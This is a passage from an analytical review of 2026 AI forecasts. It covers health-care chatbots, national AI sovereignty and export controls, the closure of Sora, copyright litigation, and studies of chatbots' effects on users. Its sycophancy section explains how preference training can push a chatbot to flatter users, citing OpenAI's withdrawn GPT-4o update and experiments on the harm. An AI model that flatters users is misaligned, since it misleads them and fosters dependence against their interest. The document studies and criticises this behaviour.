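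Shah's forecast that developers would bypass health systems came true more convincingly. OpenEvidence was already free when he made the forecast, but OpenAI's product for physicians and the new health features for patients came later. Developers may not have been motivated mainly by frustration with hospitals, since advertisers will pay to reach doctors no matter how quickly hospitals make decisions. Some developers still work through hospitals. Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic are building a health model that they will deploy first within Mayo, according to Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation*.

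The forecast of more tools for patients came true as well. Shah also wanted patients to know what the AI's help was based on, and there has been some progress on this in hospitals. A framework that Stanford HAI cites recommends telling patients about an AI tool if it could harm them and they could act on the information. For example, a hospital should tell patients when AI has drafted a reply to their email. Hospitals can't apply this rule to chatbots that patients use at home.

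Direct use grew faster than testing, as Shah expected. According to Stenlund, about 40% of US physicians used OpenEvidence in 2025, and two thirds did by October 2026. The nearest figure for testing is the number of papers on prospective trials of AI for medical images, which rose by 28.5% in 2025, from 417 to 536. The comparison is rough because those trials cover a different kind of AI, but the evidence on LLMs is weaker still. *The State of Clinical AI*, a January report that Stanford Medicine (2026) presented as a response to the gap between use and evidence, reviewed more than 500 studies and found that only 5% used real clinical data.

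## National control over AI

In 2026, many governments worried that their countries depended on AI products they couldn't inspect or easily replace, as many hospitals do. Landay told Lynch that "AI sovereignty" would gain "huge steam" as countries tried to show their independence from AI providers and from the US political system. He added that companies like Nvidia and OpenAI would probably tour other countries.

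### What a country can control

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) traces the idea of AI sovereignty partly to "Internet sovereignty", a term from a 2010 Chinese government white paper, which held that a state should control the internet within its borders. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), which Landay co-wrote, notes that politicians never agreed on what such terms meant and that authoritarian governments used them to justify censorship.

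"Hard" sovereignty means that every part of a country's AI is domestic, which is too expensive for most countries. "Soft" sovereignty means keeping some control over what the country buys from abroad. It is cheaper but can create a false sense of security, because the foreign supplier may still have more leverage.

A country can have control at one layer and none at the next:

| Layer | What control means | What can still go wrong |
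|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designing and making AI processors | Very few countries can do this, and the rest need export permission from others |
| Data centres | Owning the machines, or at least having them on home soil | A foreign owner also has to obey its own government |
| Models | Training a model, or holding a copy of one | The copy becomes outdated if new versions stop coming |
| Data | Deciding where data stays and who may use it | Local storage helps little if a foreign company can read the data |
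| Law | Being able to inspect, restrict or ban an AI system | A government may hesitate to ban something its economy relies on |

In its framework, HAI asks two questions about any policy: why the government wants less dependence, and at which layer. The usual reasons are national security, economic growth, regulatory oversight and culture. A government that fears a sudden cut-off may need only a small reserve of domestic computing power, while one that wants AI that works well in its language needs good data and a suitable model. Goals can conflict. Forcing companies to keep data in the country can help regulators but hinder international research.

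### Building a model or borrowing one

Landay described two versions of AI sovereignty, in which a country either builds its own LLM or runs someone else's on domestic chips. The second option requires a copy of the model's weights (its trained parameters), which developers of "open-weight" models publish for anyone to download.

Switzerland built its own model, Apertus, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. Apertus is weaker than the leading models, but Ticino's version translates such documents better than Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. This account comes from *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.

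Ticino could also have used an American online service or run Meta's model on Swiss machines. The table shows how well each choice protects against four risks.

| Risk | American online service | Meta's model on Swiss machines | Apertus on Swiss machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer cuts off access | No protection | The downloaded version keeps working, but there may be no new ones | Good protection |
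| US authorities demand the documents | Little protection | Good, if a Swiss organisation runs the machines | Good, on the same condition |
| The model handles local official language badly | Ticino can only adjust it as far as the company allows | Ticino can train it further | Ticino can train it further, and Swiss developers can change the original training |
| The US stops exporting chips | Little direct effect | Old machines keep working, but replacements are hard to get | The same, and training a successor also becomes difficult |

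The online service does best in the last row because its owner has the chips. A country that moves AI onto its own machines depends less on model developers but more directly on chipmakers.

Control also depends on who runs the machines. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can demand data that a US company controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, and Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight orders to suspend services in Europe and to pay compensation for certain disclosures. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) interpret these promises as an admission that customers are still exposed to US law. Two French ventures, S3NS and Bleu, offer stronger legal protection because French companies operate the clouds, though the technology comes from Google and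 Microsoft.

About 40% of the national model projects that CNAS tracks train a model from scratch. Most of the projects that disclose a base model adapt a foreign open-weight one, and three fifths of those foreign models are American. About two thirds of the models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while China's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Smaller models can be good enough for a narrow job, as in Ticino, but none of these national models comes close to the best models.

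### State-backed supercomputers

The AI Index counts clusters of AI chips that governments own or back together with companies. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), the chapter with the count, gives these totals for 2025:

| Region | Clusters |
|---|---|
| China | 85 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 44 |
| North America | 41 |
| East Asia and the Pacific, without China | 27 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8 |
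| Middle East and North Africa | 3 |
| South Asia | 2 |

Europe and Central Asia had only three clusters in 2018, and most of the growth came from joint European programmes. But a count of clusters is a poor measure of computing power. A region with ten clusters of 500 chips each would rank far above a region with a single cluster of 20,000, even though the second region has four times as many chips. The count also doesn't show who made the chips, and it leaves out private clusters, which have most of the world's capacity and which governments can often rent. The AI Index calls the count a proxy. Its data stop in 2025, so they describe conditions when Landay made the forecast, not what happened afterwards.

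### South Korea's national models

South Korea launched a contest in June 2025 to build a national model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's leading models (Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). By August 2026 four teams had built models. The start-up Motif scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, while Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG AI Research 31 (Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

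The government then eliminated Motif, although it said no model from outside the US and China had scored higher. That index counted for only 25 of the 100 points in the contest, and experts and users awarded 60. The science ministry said Motif's model was less usable than the others. Judging a model by its use as well as its benchmark scores fits the outlook's theme. But the ministry did not publish each team's results, so outsiders can't tell whether it judged well.

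The three remaining teams receive about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips in the second half of 2026, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. This probably means 1,000 for each team, because the ministry values the support at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team for six months, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*. With 1,000 chips each, the price is about $7 per chip per hour. If the teams shared 1,000, it would be an implausible $20.

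By autumn the government had decided this was too little, largely because Anthropic had previewed a much stronger model, Claude Mythos, in April. It plans a separate project from March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment, which companies must match. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won of the public investment is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 0.8 trillion is for training data. About 83% of the public money for an independent Korean model will therefore go towards computing with American chips.

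The sum is large for a government. European governments signed AI contracts worth a total of about $3.7 billion from 2013 to 2024, according to the AI Index. But the four biggest American builders of data centres together spend $3.5 billion in less than two days. The project is only part of South Korea's plans. In November President Lee Jae Myung asked parliament for another 21.3 trillion won for AI, chips and data centres in 2027, nearly twice the 2026 figure (Stan, 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*).

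The original contest will continue, but its purpose is less clear. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, quotes a Korea University professor who expects companies and public bodies to choose the stronger model if the new project succeeds. Another expert warned that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". A target of 95% of the leader's performance also rises as the leader improves, so a team can improve a lot and still fall further behind.

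South Korea has two advantages in chips that most countries lack. It has some bargaining power, because Nvidia's AI processors need advanced memory and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, are among the very few that make it. It also has a domestic designer of AI chips, FuriosaAI, which is working with Upstage.

### Mistral's open-weight model

A country without billions to spend can use model weights that someone else publishes. On October 29, the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company presents it as "sovereign AI" that customers can adapt and host themselves (Mistral). Mistral has an interest in this description because it sells sovereign AI services, but customers can run the model without Mistral's servers.

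Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral trained the model on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres for about two months. That is nearly 6 million chip-hours. South Korea gives each team it supports about 4.4 million chip-hours over half a year, which has to cover experiments as well as the final training.

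Running the model takes far less hardware than training it. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a single server with eight B200 chips. The model uses only 49 billion of its parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed. A ministry could therefore start with one server and add others as usage grows.

Large 4 gives European governments a model that no American company can withdraw. However, users depend on Mistral for the next version, and Mistral depends on Nvidia for its chips. Governments also can't fully check what data the model was trained on from its published weights. In August Landay argued that open weights aren't enough and that science and society need truly open-source models, according to Stanford HAI's *International Affairs, International Security, International Development* page. Developers of such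 models also publish the training data and code.

### Export controls

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips for years. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Kazakhstan waited a long time for the Nvidia chips in its first supercomputer because of these rules.

On October 16, China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*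 (ChinaTalk, October 2026).

The draft would let foreign customers use Chinese models online, where the developer can cut them off, but would regulate some of the exports that let them run models themselves. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates have national projects that use Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. They could keep the versions they have, but future versions might need an export licence, though possibly a simple one.

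Kazakhstan looks more exposed because its national model, AlemLLM, reportedly uses a proprietary Chinese base, and the Chinese company 01.AI gave direct technical support. The open-source exemptions might not apply to that kind of help. Kazakhstan could therefore face both American limits on its chips and Chinese limits on its model.

### How Nvidia and OpenAI courted governments

Both companies worked hard to sell AI sovereignty, as Landay expected. By June 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues had found Nvidia "AI factories" (ready-made AI data centres) in 25 countries, often in partnership with the national telephone company. They counted a site only if Nvidia or an official partner used that name, so the figure measures how widely the label is used rather than computing power. Nvidia reportedly gets about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue, from sovereign AI.

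They also found 18 projects under OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI's programme for governments. About half involved Stargate, the company's data-centre scheme, and six were only about education. These projects offer local versions of ChatGPT and local data storage, but OpenAI keeps the model weights.

The UK found that a country can have little control over a project when its partner is a foreign AI company. Its government had set up a Sovereign AI Unit with £500 million of backing, but OpenAI decided on its own to shelve the Stargate UK project. The company also distanced itself from a large project in Norway.

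Landay's forecast about the two companies came true, but both were continuing work they had already started. Nvidia's chief executive was telling countries to build sovereign AI in 2023, and OpenAI started its programme for governments in May 2025. Landay is also not a neutral judge of this market. He works as a consultant for Google, and HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS. The brief he co-wrote with Meinhardt discloses these ties and is fairly critical of all four companies.

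### Is sovereignty worth the cost?

The best argument for having some domestic AI is continuity of service. If hospitals, tax offices and the army all use one foreign service, a trade dispute or a change in the supplier's plans could stop them all at once. A weaker domestic model in reserve would keep the most important services going. Domestic operators also answer to domestic courts, and local developers have more reason to care about a language with few speakers.

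A domestic alternative can save money even if nobody uses it, because it limits what a foreign supplier can charge. Suppose a ministry pays $10 million a year for an American service. Running an open-weight model instead would cost $8 million, plus $5 million to correct its extra mistakes. The ministry should keep the American service, but the supplier can't charge more than $13 million without losing the customer. That limit holds only if the ministry can switch quickly. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), Landay compared changing a country's cloud provider to changing a cable company, only much harder.

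The case against sovereignty is strongest for small countries that want to train a leading model. South Korea's planned public investment comes to nearly $70 per resident. New Zealand has about a tenth as many people, so the same project would cost over $650 per resident, and the model might be out of date within a year. If the government made companies use the national model, those companies would be competing with foreign firms that had better AI. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* lists inefficient investment and underperformance among the main risks.

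Reliance on American chips weakens both sides' arguments, because a national model doesn't bring full independence and buying from abroad doesn't avoid the risk. Landay and HAI conclude that governments should choose which dependencies to accept instead of trying to end them all. This is sensible for most countries, and the Swiss example supports it. A limited domestic model for confidential work is much easier to justify than a national rival to Claude.

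### Announcements and actual independence

Landay's forecast came true, judging by announcements. CNAS counted 41 new government-backed projects in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024, which brought the total to 184 in 67 countries. Ten countries joined for the first time, all low- or middle-income. India now has 11 projects, more than any other country, and presented two national models, Sarvam and Param2, at a summit in February.

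"Huge steam" was a slight exaggeration, though, at least for the number of projects. Governments launched 51 in the second half of 2025, so many were already under way when Landay made the forecast. The pace of new launches then fell by about a fifth. Two fifths of the countries have only one project. CNAS also wants the US to become other countries' preferred partner for sovereign AI, so it has some reason to emphasise the demand.

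Countries made much less progress towards actual independence. Infrastructure made up 80% of the new projects, compared with 59% of all projects in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. Countries are therefore putting most of their effort into data centres, which need chips they can't make. They have gained more control over where their data goes and which models they can keep running, but hardly any over whether they can buy the next generation of hardware. Landay predicted only that countries would "try to show their independence", so this doesn't count against the forecast.

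## New interfaces, AI video and effects on users

Landay's remaining forecasts were about products for ordinary users. He told Lynch that 2026 would bring at least previews of interfaces beyond the chatbot and the web browser OpenAI had released. He also expected AI video to quickly become popular and copyright disputes to multiply.

Yang, who studies how people interact with AI, was more concerned with how such products affect their users. She worried about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the use of chatbots for companionship, and AI's influence on critical thinking and essential skills. Her call for AI that serves users' long-term good was a wish rather than a forecast, so the test is whether anyone acted on it.

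### Beyond the chatbot

The clearest change in 2026 was that AI began to work directly on people's files. In January Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, which lets Claude read, edit and create files in a folder the user chooses. The user can ask it to turn receipts into a spreadsheet and come back later for the result. OpenAI planned to combine its browser, its coding tool Codex and ChatGPT in one desktop app, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

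Landay's forecast came true, but previews alone were enough to fulfill it. Users still start Cowork with a typed request, so it changes what the AI does afterward more than how people talk to it. It is unclear how many people use such tools for everyday tasks. One new interface with known user numbers is the app for Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which showed AI videos in a feed like TikTok's. The app had about a million daily users shortly after its launch in September 2025, but soon lost more than half of them.

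### AI video after Sora

OpenAI closed the Sora app on April 26, 2026 and set a September 24 closing date for the version that other companies build into their software (OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*). Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day and had fewer than 500,000 daily users. That is a loss of more than $2 per user per day, or over $60 a month, three times the price of the cheaper subscription that included it. OpenAI was also short of computing power and wanted to use what it had for business products, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

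The closure ended a three-month-old deal with Disney. The deal would have let Sora users make videos with more than 200 Disney characters, and Disney had planned to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora app as Disney exits partnership*.

Sora's failure doesn't mean that AI video failed. When OpenAI announced the closure, Sora 2 Pro ranked 19th among video generators on Artificial Analysis, well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. No Film School's *OpenAI to Say Goodbye to Sora* named ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 as a model that seemed to have overtaken Sora, but added that Sora had never really caught on with audiences or filmmakers.

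Professional film-making may suit the technology better, because a studio can pay far more per minute of video than someone making a joke for friends. In October OpenAI was negotiating to pass Sora to a start-up that makes tools for film producers, according to *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026). The start-up's founders include the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research head, Bill Peebles. The two sides had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model's weights.

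The director David Fincher said AI had matched dialogue takes to lip movements in the Netflix film *Cliff Booth*, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*. This is a much more modest use than generating a film from a prompt. Netflix had gone further in 2025, when its series *The Eternaut* included AI-generated footage of a collapsing building.

The video forecast partly came true. AI video has real uses, as Landay expected, but the best-known consumer product closed, and there is little evidence yet that professional use has grown rapidly.

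### Copyright law

US law allows some copying without the owner's permission as "fair use". Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. AI companies argue that training turns books or films into something new. Copyright owners reply that the result competes with their work.

Two California judges ruled for AI companies in June 2025. One held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The other ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their market, but warned that such copying will often be illegal. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026. That is about $3,000 per book and about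 eight days of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's rate, which a company of that size can survive. The settlement sets no precedent on training.

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that it was not fair use for ROSS Intelligence to train a search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a rival legal database. The effect on the market is easy to see when a new product competes directly with the source of its training data, as ROSS's did. But the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, and its rulings don't bind the California courts that hear many of the AI cases, so companies still don't know whether training a chatbot or a video generator on copyrighted work is legal across the US.

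#### Disputes over video

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney, which generates images and video. In August they opposed Midjourney's attempt to narrow the case, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Midjourney relied on a Supreme Court ruling from March that limits internet providers' liability for their customers' copyright infringement. The studios replied that the ruling doesn't protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement.

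Both sides have had to disclose data. In June a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some data about their use of AI (Law360, *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*). In September the same court approved a procedure for Midjourney to copy the image and video data used for versions 4 to 8 of its models into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026). Access to that data could matter a lot, because copyright owners often can't prove what a company trained on.

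YouTube creators have sued over how companies collected their videos. In the autumn, a California judge refused to dismiss a case accusing ByteDance of scraping millions of videos and bypassing some of YouTube's technical protections (Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*). A New York judge let a similar case against the video company Runway proceed (Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*). These rulings mean only that the creators could win if their allegations are true. But bypassing technical protections is a separate offence from copying, so a fair-use defence may not be enough.

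Landay's forecast of more copyright trouble came true. It was a fairly safe one, since the studios had begun suing Midjourney in June 2025.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy can arise even if no developer wants it. After pretraining, companies commonly train a chatbot on people's preferences:

1. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each reply a score, r.
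3. The company trains the chatbot to write replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The reward model usually assumes that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

This has the same form as the formula for ranking models by pairwise votes. Now suppose the chatbot can write only A or B, and at first writes each equally often. If training works perfectly, the odds that it writes A rather than B become

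e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty.

If A is flattering, B is honest, and people prefer A 55% of the time, the difference in scores is 0.2. With β = 1, the chatbot flatters in 55% of its replies, which matches people's preference. With β = 0.05, it flatters in 98%, so a slight preference for flattery can lead to flattery in almost every reply.

Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI, which in April 2025 withdrew an update to GPT-4o that users found absurdly flattering. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. A company can use approval ratings without this result if it instructs its raters to mark flattery down and accepts that some users will like the chatbot less.

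### What sycophancy does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with human advisers. The models approved of what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Reddit voters can be harsh, so it may be reasonable to disagree with them on some of these posts, but probably not on half.

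In one of the team's experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Those who got a sycophantic version felt about 25% more "in the right" than those who got a non-sycophantic one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The researchers measured intentions, not whether anyone apologised. They had set the sycophantic version to approve of users about as often as leading commercial models do.

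Yang worked on a longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. People with the sycophantic AI ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference was small, a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.20), and people with the sycophantic AI didn't spend less time with other people.

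In a separate test, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI more often praised its objective advice. Competition may not solve the problem, because a company that makes its chatbot more honest may lose customers to one that doesn't.

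### Companionship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's first impressions of a friendly AI last. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activations to make it more or less eager for a relationship, and 2,028 UK adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points.

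Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Sadness at the end of conversations averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and grew over the month. Yet four weeks of conversations had no discernible benefit for people's psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term ratings that companies typically use in training overstate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

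The longest study is weaker evidence of cause and effect. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also co-authored by Yang, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed more engaged with their chatbots reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with people in person. But the researchers measured engagement, in-person contact and later well-being in the same follow-up survey. Someone who lost touch with friends for another reason might have turned to a chatbot afterwards. The 63% who didn't answer the second survey may also differ from those who did.

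An experiment with ordinary ChatGPT users avoids much of this problem. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), again including Yang, randomly assigned 625 people to give up AI assistants for one day or two weeks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the one-day group, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks later, the difference was 0.16 among the 442 people who responded. Broader well-being did not change.

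Surprisingly, 84% of these people used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, not company. Some said that without ChatGPT they had asked friends or colleagues for help. Because participants knew they had given up AI and loneliness was self-reported, their expectations could explain part of such a small effect.

Companion chatbots can also help. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which they temporarily relieved loneliness, about as well as talking to a human stranger and better than watching YouTube. But in one study, texting a chatbot every day helped less than texting a randomly chosen fellow participant. A chatbot is probably better than nothing for a lonely person, but a poor replacement for company they could otherwise have had.

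### Skills

The results on learning seem to contradict each other. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, with or without an AI assistant. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let about half of them use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a third experiment, in which Shen and Tamkin studied software developers learning with or without AI. All three experiments then tested everyone without AI.

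| Experiment | People | Score after using AI | Score without AI throughout | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first test | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues, second test | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | 17% lower | – | −0.74 |
| Contractor and Reyes, same day | 211 | 63.5% | 56.3% | +0.28 |
| Contractor and Reyes, a week later | 211 at the start | 53.9% | 50.0% | +0.21 |

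Liu and colleagues' first result is probably too large. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. The AI group therefore kept some weak participants whom the researchers would have removed from the other group. In the second test, they fixed this by using a pretest without AI, and the effect fell by more than half. People who had used AI were also no longer significantly more likely to give up on problems.

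The remaining disagreement probably comes from how people used AI. In Liu and colleagues' second test, 61% of people with the assistant said they mainly asked it for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. Contractor and Reyes's students mostly asked for explanations, and only 9% of those who used AI just had it do the work. The students also knew a test was coming and that their pay depended on it. Liu and colleagues paid people the same for right and wrong answers and took the assistant away without warning.

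People chose whether to ask for hints or answers, so differences in motivation may explain part of this pattern. Still, it appears in both studies and makes practical sense. A student who asks an AI why carbon capture is expensive has to think about the reply. Christin had complained to Lynch about students who paste in a finished essay, which doesn't require that thought.

Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same amount of time, so they did not measure the risk that students at home may finish sooner and study less. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared how students did on maths questions that AI can easily answer and on questions it can't, before and after ChatGPT's release. In supervised tests, students' retention on the easy-for-AI questions fell relative to the others. In unsupervised tests, their odds of a correct answer rose by 85%, presumably because many students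 used AI during the test. A school that looked only at the unsupervised scores would have concluded that its students were learning more.

### Did anyone judge products by their long-term effects?

Yang was one of the researchers, helping with three of these studies within a year of stating her wish. Kirk's team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so the interest extends beyond Stanford. These studies are also the kind of fine-grained research on what AI does that Christin wanted more of.

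Companies changed less. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, a month before Yang's interview appeared. Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, the model should avoid sycophancy and should not encourage reliance that isn't in the user's interest. This is close to what Yang asked for, but an instruction to the model doesn't show how users fared a year later.

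*Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) attributes OpenAI's closure of Sora to computing costs in its summary. Its headline, however, claims that OpenAI closed Sora "for the same reason" Altman deleted TikTok, which could suggest that the company withdrew it for its users' sake. Altman did say he had become "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora.

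Lawmakers have focused on the most serious dangers. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. The law doesn't require companies to show that their products leave users better off, or even no worse off.

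Such a requirement would be hard to meet because models change faster than long-term studies can follow them. Zhang and colleagues collected data from September 2024 to May 2026, and by the end companies had replaced most of the models in use at the start. Kirk and colleagues partly avoided this problem by varying one trait, the model's eagerness for a relationship, and measuring its effect over a month. Their result may still be useful for later models with the same trait. A company could run the same kind of trial before release, but there is no sign that any leading company made a launch depend on one in 2026.
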